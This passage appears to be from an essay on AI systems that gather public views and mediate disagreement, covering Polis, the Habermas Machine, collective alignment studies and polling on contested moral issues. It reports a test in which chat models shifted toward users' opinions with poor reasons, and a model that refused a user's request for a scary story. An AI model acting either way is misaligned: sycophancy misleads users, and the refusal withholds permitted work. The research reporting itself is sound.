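| What the two AIs report | Gus's new probability | Ivy's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both predict a shortage | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Only Gus's AI predicts a shortage | 0.90 | 0.02 |

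If the AIs agree, Gus and Ivy both end up opposing the cap, although neither has come to trust the other's source. If the AIs disagree, the neighbours are further apart than when they had only one AI. This remedy therefore suits questions on which good informants from both sides are likely to agree. These may include questions about false election claims, since both Grok and ChatGPT rejected such claims in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues. The remedy also requires Ivy to believe that her AI reached its answer independently. If she suspects that both AIs learned from the same biased data, she will learn little from their agreement. He and colleagues never showed anyone two chatbots' verdicts on the same headline, so their experiment doesn't show how people would react.

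If none of this works, an AI can still ask Ivy whether she would support the cap if it were certain to cause a shortage. She would say no, as Gus would, which would show that they disagree about whom to trust rather than about what the city owes its tenants.

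## Deliberation and AI systems that collect public views

Gus and Ivy might both accept a report on housing supply if an expert from each side had checked it. The organisers of America in One Room took this approach for a weekend of political discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters, a random sample from across the United States, met in Dallas in September 2019. Experts with opposing views had checked the balance of the briefing materials, which gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. The voters read these materials, then discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

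Participants privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. They did not have to reach a consensus or vote in front of each other. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without the briefing or the discussions, and their views hardly changed.

Democrats and Republicans began sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. They moved closer on 22 of these, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the changes as significant. Averaging their results by topic gives these gaps between the parties' mean ratings:

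| Topic | Proposals | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Some views changed sharply. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. But the gap between the parties grew slightly on the Green New Deal, on expanding oil and gas production, and on taxing capital gains like wages. Overall, about three quarters of the distance between them remained after participants spent a weekend with the same briefing materials and experts.

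The 0-to-10 scale may explain some of the narrowing. Support for a programme that protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children rose from 4.6 to 6.1 among Republicans and from 8.7 to 9.3 among Democrats. Democrats could not have risen as far as Republicans did, because their average would have passed 10. So the two parties may have been updating in parallel, with the scale limiting how far Democrats could move. Similarly, people who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals, but they could only stay put or move inwards. They moved more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes, so the scale can't be the whole explanation.

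### Facts or company

The experiment can't show whether information or discussion changed people's minds, because every participant got both. Fishkin and colleagues point out that in earlier events of this kind, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion matters, but people also learn facts from discussion. Democrats whose support for the minimum wage fell were worried about applying one figure to places with very different economies, a concern they could have heard from an expert, a moderator's summary or a shop owner in their group. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Listeners who hear a story about someone's cousin learn how the immigration system works, and they may also come to care more about the people in it.

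Researchers could better separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of meeting opponents by adding more groups. One group would get only the briefing, another would meet opponents without it, and a third would read transcripts of the discussions, to get the same arguments without meeting anyone. The result matters for AI systems that collect public views, because such a system could send a briefing to a million people far more easily than it could arrange for each of them to spend a weekend with an opponent.

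Meeting opponents probably made people feel warmer toward them. Members of each party initially rated the other at about 20 degrees on the feelings thermometer. These ratings rose by 13 or 14 degrees, while the control group's stayed the same. As in the AI experiments of Kim and colleagues, hostility could fall while a large disagreement on policy remained.

The changes on policy seem to have faded. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually went back to their old views, though they became more likely to take part in civil society. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects disappeared but that participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later. The organisers have since held further rounds, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan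 Support for Polarizing Issues* reports many significant moves towards agreement on reforms such as voter access. If these changes also fade, a city that consulted people this way would have to decide whether to use their views from the end of the deliberation or from a year later.

### Polis and the rules for a chatbot

Polis, an open-source platform, allows much larger groups to take part without travelling. Users write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software then sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns. To find statements that appeal to every group, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

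*group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees × …*

If 95% of one group and 20% of the other support a rent cap, the cap scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If 70% of each group supports a proposal to speed up building permits, that proposal scores 0.49. It would score higher than the cap even if the first group were so large that more people in total supported the cap. Community Notes works on a similar principle.

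In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask the American public how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. A typical participant voted on about 34 of these, or one in eight.

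Anthropic (2023) reported high consensus on most statements. Huang and colleagues kept those with a consensus score of at least 0.723, or roughly 85% agreement in each of the two groups. They turned these into a "constitution" of 75 principles, then trained one model on it and another on principles Anthropic had chosen. The two models did equally well on math and language tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

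Polis also found two groups among the voters, one nearly twice the size of the other. The groups disagreed on whether an AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and on whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement passed, so the constitution doesn't mention the conflict.

Some of the principles that passed, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable", are so general that it is hard to imagine anyone voting for the opposite. A more specific principle was to choose the "least scary" response. When a user requested a very scary story about death, the model with the public's principles refused, while the other model began telling one. The people who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary had probably not thought about users who want to be scared. Huang and colleagues also let the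 model decide what to do when two principles conflicted, and they acknowledge that such choices need much more human input.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly unfair, because a statement that one group rejects can't score well however large the other group is. But this protects only minorities that Polis identifies as groups. A rule that would harm people with a particular disability, who make up 10% of each of two groups, would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass if everyone else supported it. A fixed threshold is also much harder to reach when the software divides people into more groups. With 85% agreement in every group, a statement scores 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.44 if there are five.

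### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that somebody has written. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented a system that writes them. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stresses the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include some of its developers, describe how it works:

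1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each member's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the best drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
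5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts and holds another election.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers which drafts people prefer instead of asking them. Members vote on the finalists, but they never see a draft that the second model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

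Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's version. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight. When the researchers repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of people in the UK, views converged on certain topics, but evidently not on all.

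Some of this convergence might have happened without an AI, since writing down an opinion and criticising a statement both make people think. When Zhu and colleagues pooled the results of their experiment, arguing with an AI did not clearly reduce hostility more than writing an essay alone, although the essay group was small.

What the machine presents as common ground also depends on how its designers count preferences. An earlier version could either maximise everyone's average predicted satisfaction or protect the least satisfied person. Suppose it predicts these ratings, out of 10, for two drafts on the rent cap:

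| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap all rents | 7 | 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Cap rents for current tenants and exempt new buildings | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 |

The first draft wins if the system compares average ratings, and the second wins if it compares lowest ratings, even though everyone's opinions are the same in both cases. People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If Ben could get the system to predict that he would rate the second draft 10, its average would rise to 7.3 and it would win under both rules. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings partly because they give people less reason to overstate how strongly they feel.

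Another limit is that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A good representative would need a person's reasons for holding a position. If Ana's representative were given only her support for the cap, it might bargain with Ben's over whose interests should come first, although Ana and Ben already agree about that.

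### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the document.

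People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes to its Model Spec, put off others and rejected the rest. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

The 80% figure measures how well participants agreed with OpenAI's document, as an AI interpreted it, not with one another. The average would be 80% if everyone agreed with the document on four prompts out of five. It would also be 80% if 800 people agreed with it on every prompt and a minority of 200 agreed on none. OpenAI concentrated on shared preferences and left disagreement for later research. It also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final changes.

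The same participants had also scored criteria for a good answer, from −10 to +10, and some had written their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published these criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that conflict. The core version has up to four per prompt, chosen because they were popular and compatible with one another, so comparing the two versions shows which criteria are lost in a search for consensus.

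In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list includes stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral tone instead of scolding the user. Both had positive average scores, though it would be difficult to do both. Under the core list, which contains neither, the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. An AI company could train a model on this shorter list without learning that people disagreed about whether a chatbot should pass moral judgement on its users.

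Hitzig and colleagues then had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The full list matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs of answers, and the core list on 76%. Leaving out the conflicts did not seem to reduce accuracy, but opposing preferences partly cancel out in a combined ranking, and the answers were all versions of the one the crowd had liked best in the original study, which left people less to disagree about. Predictions of individual choices from either list were right only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

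### Whether these methods find agreement or produce it

A method that searches for a consensus statement will usually find one, however divided people are. Suppose the four people in the rent thread had no common ground at all, and each draft by the Habermas Machine had a 5% chance of being bland enough for all of them to sign. With 32 independent drafts, the chance of getting at least one such statement would be

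*1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81*

Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement of the machine's statements. The election may well select drafts that capture what people share, but it would also select drafts that offend nobody, and the level of endorsement doesn't show which kind it selected.

Polis has a similar bias towards vague wording. If 95% of each group agrees that tenants deserve fair treatment, the statement scores 0.90. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other agree that a tenant of twenty years should come before a newcomer, the statement scores 0.24. The city would therefore learn least about who should have priority, which is the question it most needs to settle. This objection applies less to America in One Room, because its organisers chose specific proposals in advance and didn't look for ones that both parties would accept. It found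 less agreement, but that agreement is better evidence.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that the Habermas Machine conflicts with Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas doesn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. If someone signs a statement because its wording is soothing, nobody has given them a reason to change their mind.

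Researchers could test for false consensus by giving a system a question that they know divides people. They could recruit 50 people who would give a vacant flat to a current tenant and 50 who would give it to a newcomer, then count how often the system still reports agreement. They could also ask everyone who signs a statement to apply it to a specific case. If all 100 sign "Everyone deserves a secure home in a growing city" but then split 50 to 50 over the flat, they disagree about something the statement's wording hid.

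Moral graph elicitation goes some way towards this by asking people which of two values would be the wiser guide in a particular situation. Ben and Cara might agree that loyalty to long-standing residents is wiser when a landlord wants to evict a pensioner, and that openness to newcomers is wiser when the city plans a new district. They might find that they disagree only where the two situations overlap, as they do over the vacant flat. The method still depends on what people mean by "wiser". Cara might choose openness because she has come to see its merits or because it sounds like what a wise person would say. And if people compare values in many situations but never in the one where those values clash, the results will overstate how much the city's residents agree.

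The defence of agreed statements is that they can guide action even when they leave some conflicts open. Almost everybody accepted the general principles about sticking to facts in the public's constitution for Anthropic's chatbot. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with those principles explained why it was real, while the model with Anthropic's own principles declined to give a view.

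People can also agree on precise rules. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered waiting time and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. Critics thought it might be unfair to older people and that it ignored urgency. Experts, patients and advocates negotiated a formula that weighs ten variables. They didn't have to agree on how to value an extra year of life for an old person compared with a young one, yet the formula determines who gets the next kidney. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it. But the process took 20 years, and using AI to draft a statement in seconds doesn't involve the same negotiation.

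In the rent thread, a precise agreement might be conditional: "Cap rents now, and lift the cap if building falls by more than a tenth." Ana could sign because she expects building to continue. Ben could sign because he expects the cap to be gone within a few years. Cara would refuse because she wants the cap whatever happens to building. Ana and Ben can accept the same rule despite disagreeing about the facts, while Cara's disagreement about values remains visible.

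### Showing people where they disagree

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI should make disagreement visible. Their main concern is sycophancy in chat assistants. Even if a company trained its model to represent a wide range of views, each user would still hear mostly their own. They want an assistant to say when a view is only one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only when given a good reason. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both often shifted towards the user's opinion on contested questions and gave poor reasons for doing so.

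Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that systems which combine many people's views are still necessary, but their argument applies to those systems too. When Cara criticises a draft on the rent cap, the Habermas Machine can look for softer wording that neither she nor Ben minds. A system built to show disagreement would instead show her Ben's objection, that giving current tenants priority would leave fewer homes for future renters, and let her decide whether she still wants the change.

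Such a system could also publish more than one statement. *Habermolt* describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a *slate*, a short list of statements that represents people's opinions in proportion to how many hold them. In a city of 100,000 people with a slate of four, a view that 25,000 people share would have a claim to one of the places. Cara's position could then appear in her own terms next to Ben's, and the council would know that it still had to choose between them.

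A map of opinion groups can make the public look more divided than it is. The clustering method that Polis uses will divide any crowd into groups, even one whose opinions vary smoothly, so two clusters don't prove that there are two camps. In the Dutch study by Koudenburg and Kashima, people who thought society had split into camps over a topic were more inclined to avoid it. A city could reduce this risk by replacing the map with answers to specific questions, such as how many people would accept a rent cap that exempts new buildings, how many would keep it if there were a housing shortage, and how many would give a vacant flat to a newcomer.

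## Conflicts that shared facts have not settled

Pollsters have long asked whether people would still support the death penalty if it did not deter murder, much as a city might ask who would keep a rent cap despite a shortage. In 1991, 76% of Americans supported the death penalty. When Gallup asked supporters to suppose that new evidence showed it did not lower the murder rate, support fell to 52%. By this test, about a third of the supporters resembled Ana, whose view of the rent cap depends on a forecast, and the rest resembled Cara, whose view does not.

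Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, found even less sensitivity to the facts. They surveyed 500 people in northern California, of whom 59% favoured the death penalty and 31% opposed it. Respondents generally knew little about the factual issues, and said their attitude would stay the same even if their belief about deterrence were wrong.

But people can give the same answer when the facts change without that answer expressing a value. Ellsworth and Ross's respondents tended to endorse every reason that favoured their side, which suggests that the reasons did not produce the attitude. Ellsworth and Ross thought the attitude might instead reflect a person's ideological self-image. Gross (1998), in *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, likewise compares saying "I'm for the death penalty" to supporting a baseball team. He describes a 1994 poll in which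 people first heard an argument for the death penalty, an argument against it, both or neither. Support was between 78% and 82% in all four groups.

Many supporters of the death penalty give a reason that no crime statistic could refute. In 1991, 50% of them cited "a life for a life", 19% wanted to stop murderers from killing again, and only 13% mentioned deterrence. Yet about 32% dropped their support when asked to assume that the death penalty does not deter murder. For some, deterrence may have been a secondary reason. Others may have wanted to seem open to evidence.

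Gross's figures allow a rough check on the answers to Gallup's question. In 1991, 51% of Americans believed the death penalty was a deterrent, and support for it fell by 24 points when people were asked to suppose it was not. If everyone who switched was a believer, about 47% of believers supported the death penalty only because of deterrence. Belief in deterrence fell from about 60% in the years up to 1990 to 45% in 1997, so support should have fallen by about 7 points. But support stayed between 70% and 76% from 1982 to 1996, with no trend. People may therefore overestimate how much a fact would change their views. The evidence is weak because those who stopped believing in deterrence may have cared least about it, and most people thought crime was still rising.

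The answers also depend on which fact the pollster chooses. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* (2025) describes a Harris poll from December 2003 in which 69% supported the death penalty, but only 37% said they would still support it if they believed that "quite a substantial number of innocent people" were convicted of murder. Someone who wants killers to get what they deserve can ignore whether executions deter murder, but has to care whether the people convicted are guilty. A researcher who asked only about deterrence would therefore attribute too much of the conflict to values.

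Support for the death penalty also depends on the alternative. According to *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, support in 1991 would have dropped from 76% to 53% if the alternative was life imprisonment. Some people who say they favour executions may mainly fear that murderers will get out. There was no crime for which a majority of Ellsworth and Ross's respondents wanted to execute everyone convicted of it, even when they had endorsed a mandatory death penalty.

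### Abortion

Some of the disagreement over abortion is about facts, such as when a fetus can feel pain, what pregnancy does to a woman's health, and whether a ban prevents abortions or sends women elsewhere for them. But people also disagree about *moral status*, meaning whether and how much a being's interests count, and about *bodily autonomy*, a person's right to decide what happens to her own body.

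If scientists proved that a fetus cannot feel pain before a certain week, someone who thinks moral status begins with the capacity to feel might accept abortion until then. Someone who thinks it begins at conception would not change her mind, and neither would someone who thinks the law may never force a woman to continue a pregnancy, whatever the status of the fetus. The last two might agree that a fetus has the same moral status as a newborn and still disagree about what the law may require of a woman.

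Hout, Perrett and Cowan (2022) found in *Stasis and Sorting of Americans' Abortion Opinions* that Americans disagree about legal abortion roughly as much as they did in the 1970s, but the disagreement now falls more between liberals and conservatives. On a six-point scale of support for legal abortion, the average among conservatives fell from 3.8 in 1974 to 2.7 in 2004. It then levelled off, while support among liberals rose. Hogenboom-Jones (2026) reports in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* that 75% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans say abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances.

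*Deceptively Stable?* finds that fifty years of stable totals conceal partisan shifts, so the stability doesn't show that people's values are fixed. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out how much of the shift came from people moving to the party that shared their view and how much came from people adopting their party's view.

Overall opinion has also shifted since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. In the quarter century before that, most Americans consistently wanted abortion legal in only a few circumstances or none. In May 2026, they were almost evenly divided, with 49% holding that view and 48% wanting it legal in all or most circumstances. People learned nothing new about fetuses from the ruling, but it made their opinions more consequential, and a person who disapproves of abortion may still not want her state to ban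 it.

Many people hold views between the two camps, so the size of each camp depends on the question. In January 2026, Pew Research Center found that at least 56% of adults in each group, white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Gallup's figure is much lower, at 48%, probably in part because Gallup offers the answer "legal only in a few circumstances", which 32% chose. *How Americans Understand Abortion* (2020) reports that the usual labels fit people's views poorly. When Americans discuss abortion, they talk as much about what comes before and after it, including contraception, money, the couple's relationship and the possibility of adoption. An AI could ask about these things without first making people choose a camp.

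### A moral divide that narrowed

Support for same-sex marriage in the US rose sharply after the 1990s, when the conflict over it might have looked likely to last as long as the one over abortion. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that 27% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2022 and 2023. The share who considered same-sex relations morally acceptable rose by nearly 30 points in the two decades after 2001, so people changed their moral judgements as well as their views on the law.

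*Generational replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, can explain only part of this change. Suppose half of adults in 2022 had been too young to be polled in 1996, and that entire half supported same-sex marriage. If support among the rest had stayed at 27%, total support would have been about 64%. The older people who died were probably less supportive than average, which would raise this figure somewhat, but young people were not unanimous, which would lower it. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds.

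Facts and personal contact could both have changed people's views on same-sex marriage, and their effects are hard to separate. Someone who expected same-sex marriage to harm children or weaken other people's marriages could compare that forecast with what happened after the first states allowed it. By 2025, the United States had more than 800,000 married same-sex couples. Someone who got to know one of these couples might have learned that her forecast was wrong, come to care more about the couple's happiness, or both. The polls don't show which happened. To find out, researchers would have had to ask the same people every few years whom they knew, what they expected, and whether they would still object if the harm never came.

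The recent decline suggests the change may not be permanent. Support fell to 65% in 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). If Republicans are about 30% of adults, this accounts for about 5 of the 6 points lost nationally. These figures are rough because the national poll had a margin of error of 4 points. But four or five years is too short for much generational replacement, and party switching alone would not lower the national total.

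Many Republicans seem to have changed either their minds about same-sex couples or what they tell pollsters since 2022. No research finding since then obviously explains this, but a change in what the party expects of its members might. If so, party loyalty may also have helped raise Republican support earlier, and some of the agreement in 2022 was less secure than it looked.

It is unclear why opinion moved so much further on same-sex marriage than on abortion. Opponents of same-sex marriage may have relied more on forecasts that experience could test, whereas no experience shows when moral status begins. Whatever the reason, a disagreement that has lasted 20 years despite the available facts may still end in the next 20.

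### What makes a moral disagreement radical

Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, describe a kind of conflict that discussion and democratic decisions do not seem to resolve. They list seven features that such disagreements typically have, though not every case has all of them:

- *Collision:* incompatible views meet where people need a common policy, and no policy can respect them all.
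- *Intransigence:* the disagreement continues even when everyone means well and has plenty of time, and a new law does not end it.
- *Intensity:* people react strongly, often because the issue is tied to their identity, and compromise feels threatening.
- *Polarisation:* views move towards two opposed positions.
- *Censure:* people try to silence or stigmatise the other side, so public discussion becomes harder.
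- *Social disruption:* the conflict spreads through communities and whole societies.
- *Contested epistemologies:* the sides disagree about which evidence and which informants to trust.

Most of these are matters of degree, and a dispute can become more or less radical over time. Lyreskog and colleagues also argue that the subject of a radical dispute need not be important in itself. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, two societies fight over which end of a boiled egg to break. A real quarrel over eggs could become radical if the eggs came to stand for tradition or group identity.

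A radical disagreement is not necessarily a value disagreement. Loyalty can produce intensity, polarisation and censure, and distrust can produce contested epistemologies, as it did between Gus and Ivy. Intransigence comes closest to residual disagreement, but it is the hardest feature to observe, because nobody has tested whether the two sides of the abortion debate would still disagree under ideal conditions. Lyreskog and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis without data, and they accept that a radical disagreement may fade over a generation. Researchers could use their list of features to describe a conflict, but would need other evidence to find out whether differing values underlie it.

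### CONSIDER

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) present CONSIDER, a prototype that lets one person discuss such a conflict with an AI. Their goal is *value clarification*, or helping people understand what they are committed to and where an opponent's commitments differ. They take this idea from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that people who never face a serious challenge hold their beliefs out of habit. They do not want the prototype to bring people closer together, and they point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking with a chatbot may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the machine.

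A conversation has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to a specific question.
2. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct or confirm.
3. A second agent writes a profile of an opponent, including the opponent's values, claims and non-negotiable commitments.
4. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to identify where the disagreement lies, separating disputes about what causes what from disputes about which value should come first.
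5. Other agents analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement and assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

The profile is fixed before the argument starts, to make it harder for the AI to drift towards the user's opinion. This is a sensible defence against sycophancy, but the profile may still be a caricature. Researchers could check by showing it to people who hold the opposing view and asking whether they recognise themselves in it.

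The prototype cannot search for evidence. If Ana told it that rent caps never reduce supply, it could check her claim only against its training data. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues partly address this by instructing it to explore factual claims conditionally instead of always disputing them. It can then ask stipulated-facts questions, which can help classify a disagreement but not settle it.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might come to prefer it to talking with people, adopt its wording as their own, treat the exchange as a contest, or end up more entrenched. Nobody has tested whether it clarifies anyone's values. In a simple trial, people could predict how they would answer several stipulated-facts questions, half of them could use CONSIDER, and researchers could check a week later whose predictions were more accurate. In a harder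 trial, users would be paired with real opponents, and each would try to state the other's position in terms the other accepts.

### Terms that both sides can accept

An AI that has located a conflict of values can still look for a settlement, but offering money may make things worse. Psychologists use the term *sacred values* for those that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by presenting people with hypothetical peace deals. In each deal, their own side would give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added money, and others added a symbolic concession by the other side. Among people who held the issue sacred, money increased opposition to compromise, while symbolic concessions reduced it.

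The rent model cannot produce this result because any added benefit raises a person's score. If the city offered Cara's elderly neighbour a large payment to leave her home of 20 years, the payment would count in favour of the move in the model. But Cara might take the offer as an insult and become less willing to discuss the plan.

The finding warrants caution for two reasons. The deals were hypothetical, so people gave up no real money by refusing, and some may have refused to show loyalty. The offers may also have changed people's factual beliefs. People may see a concession as a sign that the other side is serious about peace, and a payment as an attempt to buy surrender. Researchers could test this by asking people, after each version, how likely they think the other side is to keep its word. If people with the same expectations still reacted differently to money and to a concession,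 the sacred-values explanation would be stronger.

An AI could apply the finding by asking people early on what they would never sell, and what the other side could say or do that would matter to them. The death penalty may be an example of a conflict where such terms go beyond money. Gross describes state surveys by William Bowers and colleagues in which support for execution dropped sharply when the alternative was life in prison without parole, and dropped further when the prisoner would also have to work to pay the victims' families. Gross warns that the questions were forcefully worded and that interviewers repeated them with ever stronger alternatives, which may have pushed people into agreeing. But the answers suggest that some people who want retribution would accept a form of it that opponents of execution could accept too.

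People who disagree about abortion law might still agree on better access to contraception, though some object to that too, or on more money for new parents. These measures could reduce the number of women who have to decide whether to have an abortion, but they would not settle what the law should allow the women who still face that decision. An AI should report that question as open.

Someone still has to decide moral questions that shared facts don't settle. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that an AI's controversial answers lack sufficient justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree morally. They argue that this holds whether the AI's values are collected from a crowd, learned from people's ratings of its answers, or written into a constitution. A legislature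 may have no better answer on abortion than an AI does, but people who lose the vote can campaign to replace its members.
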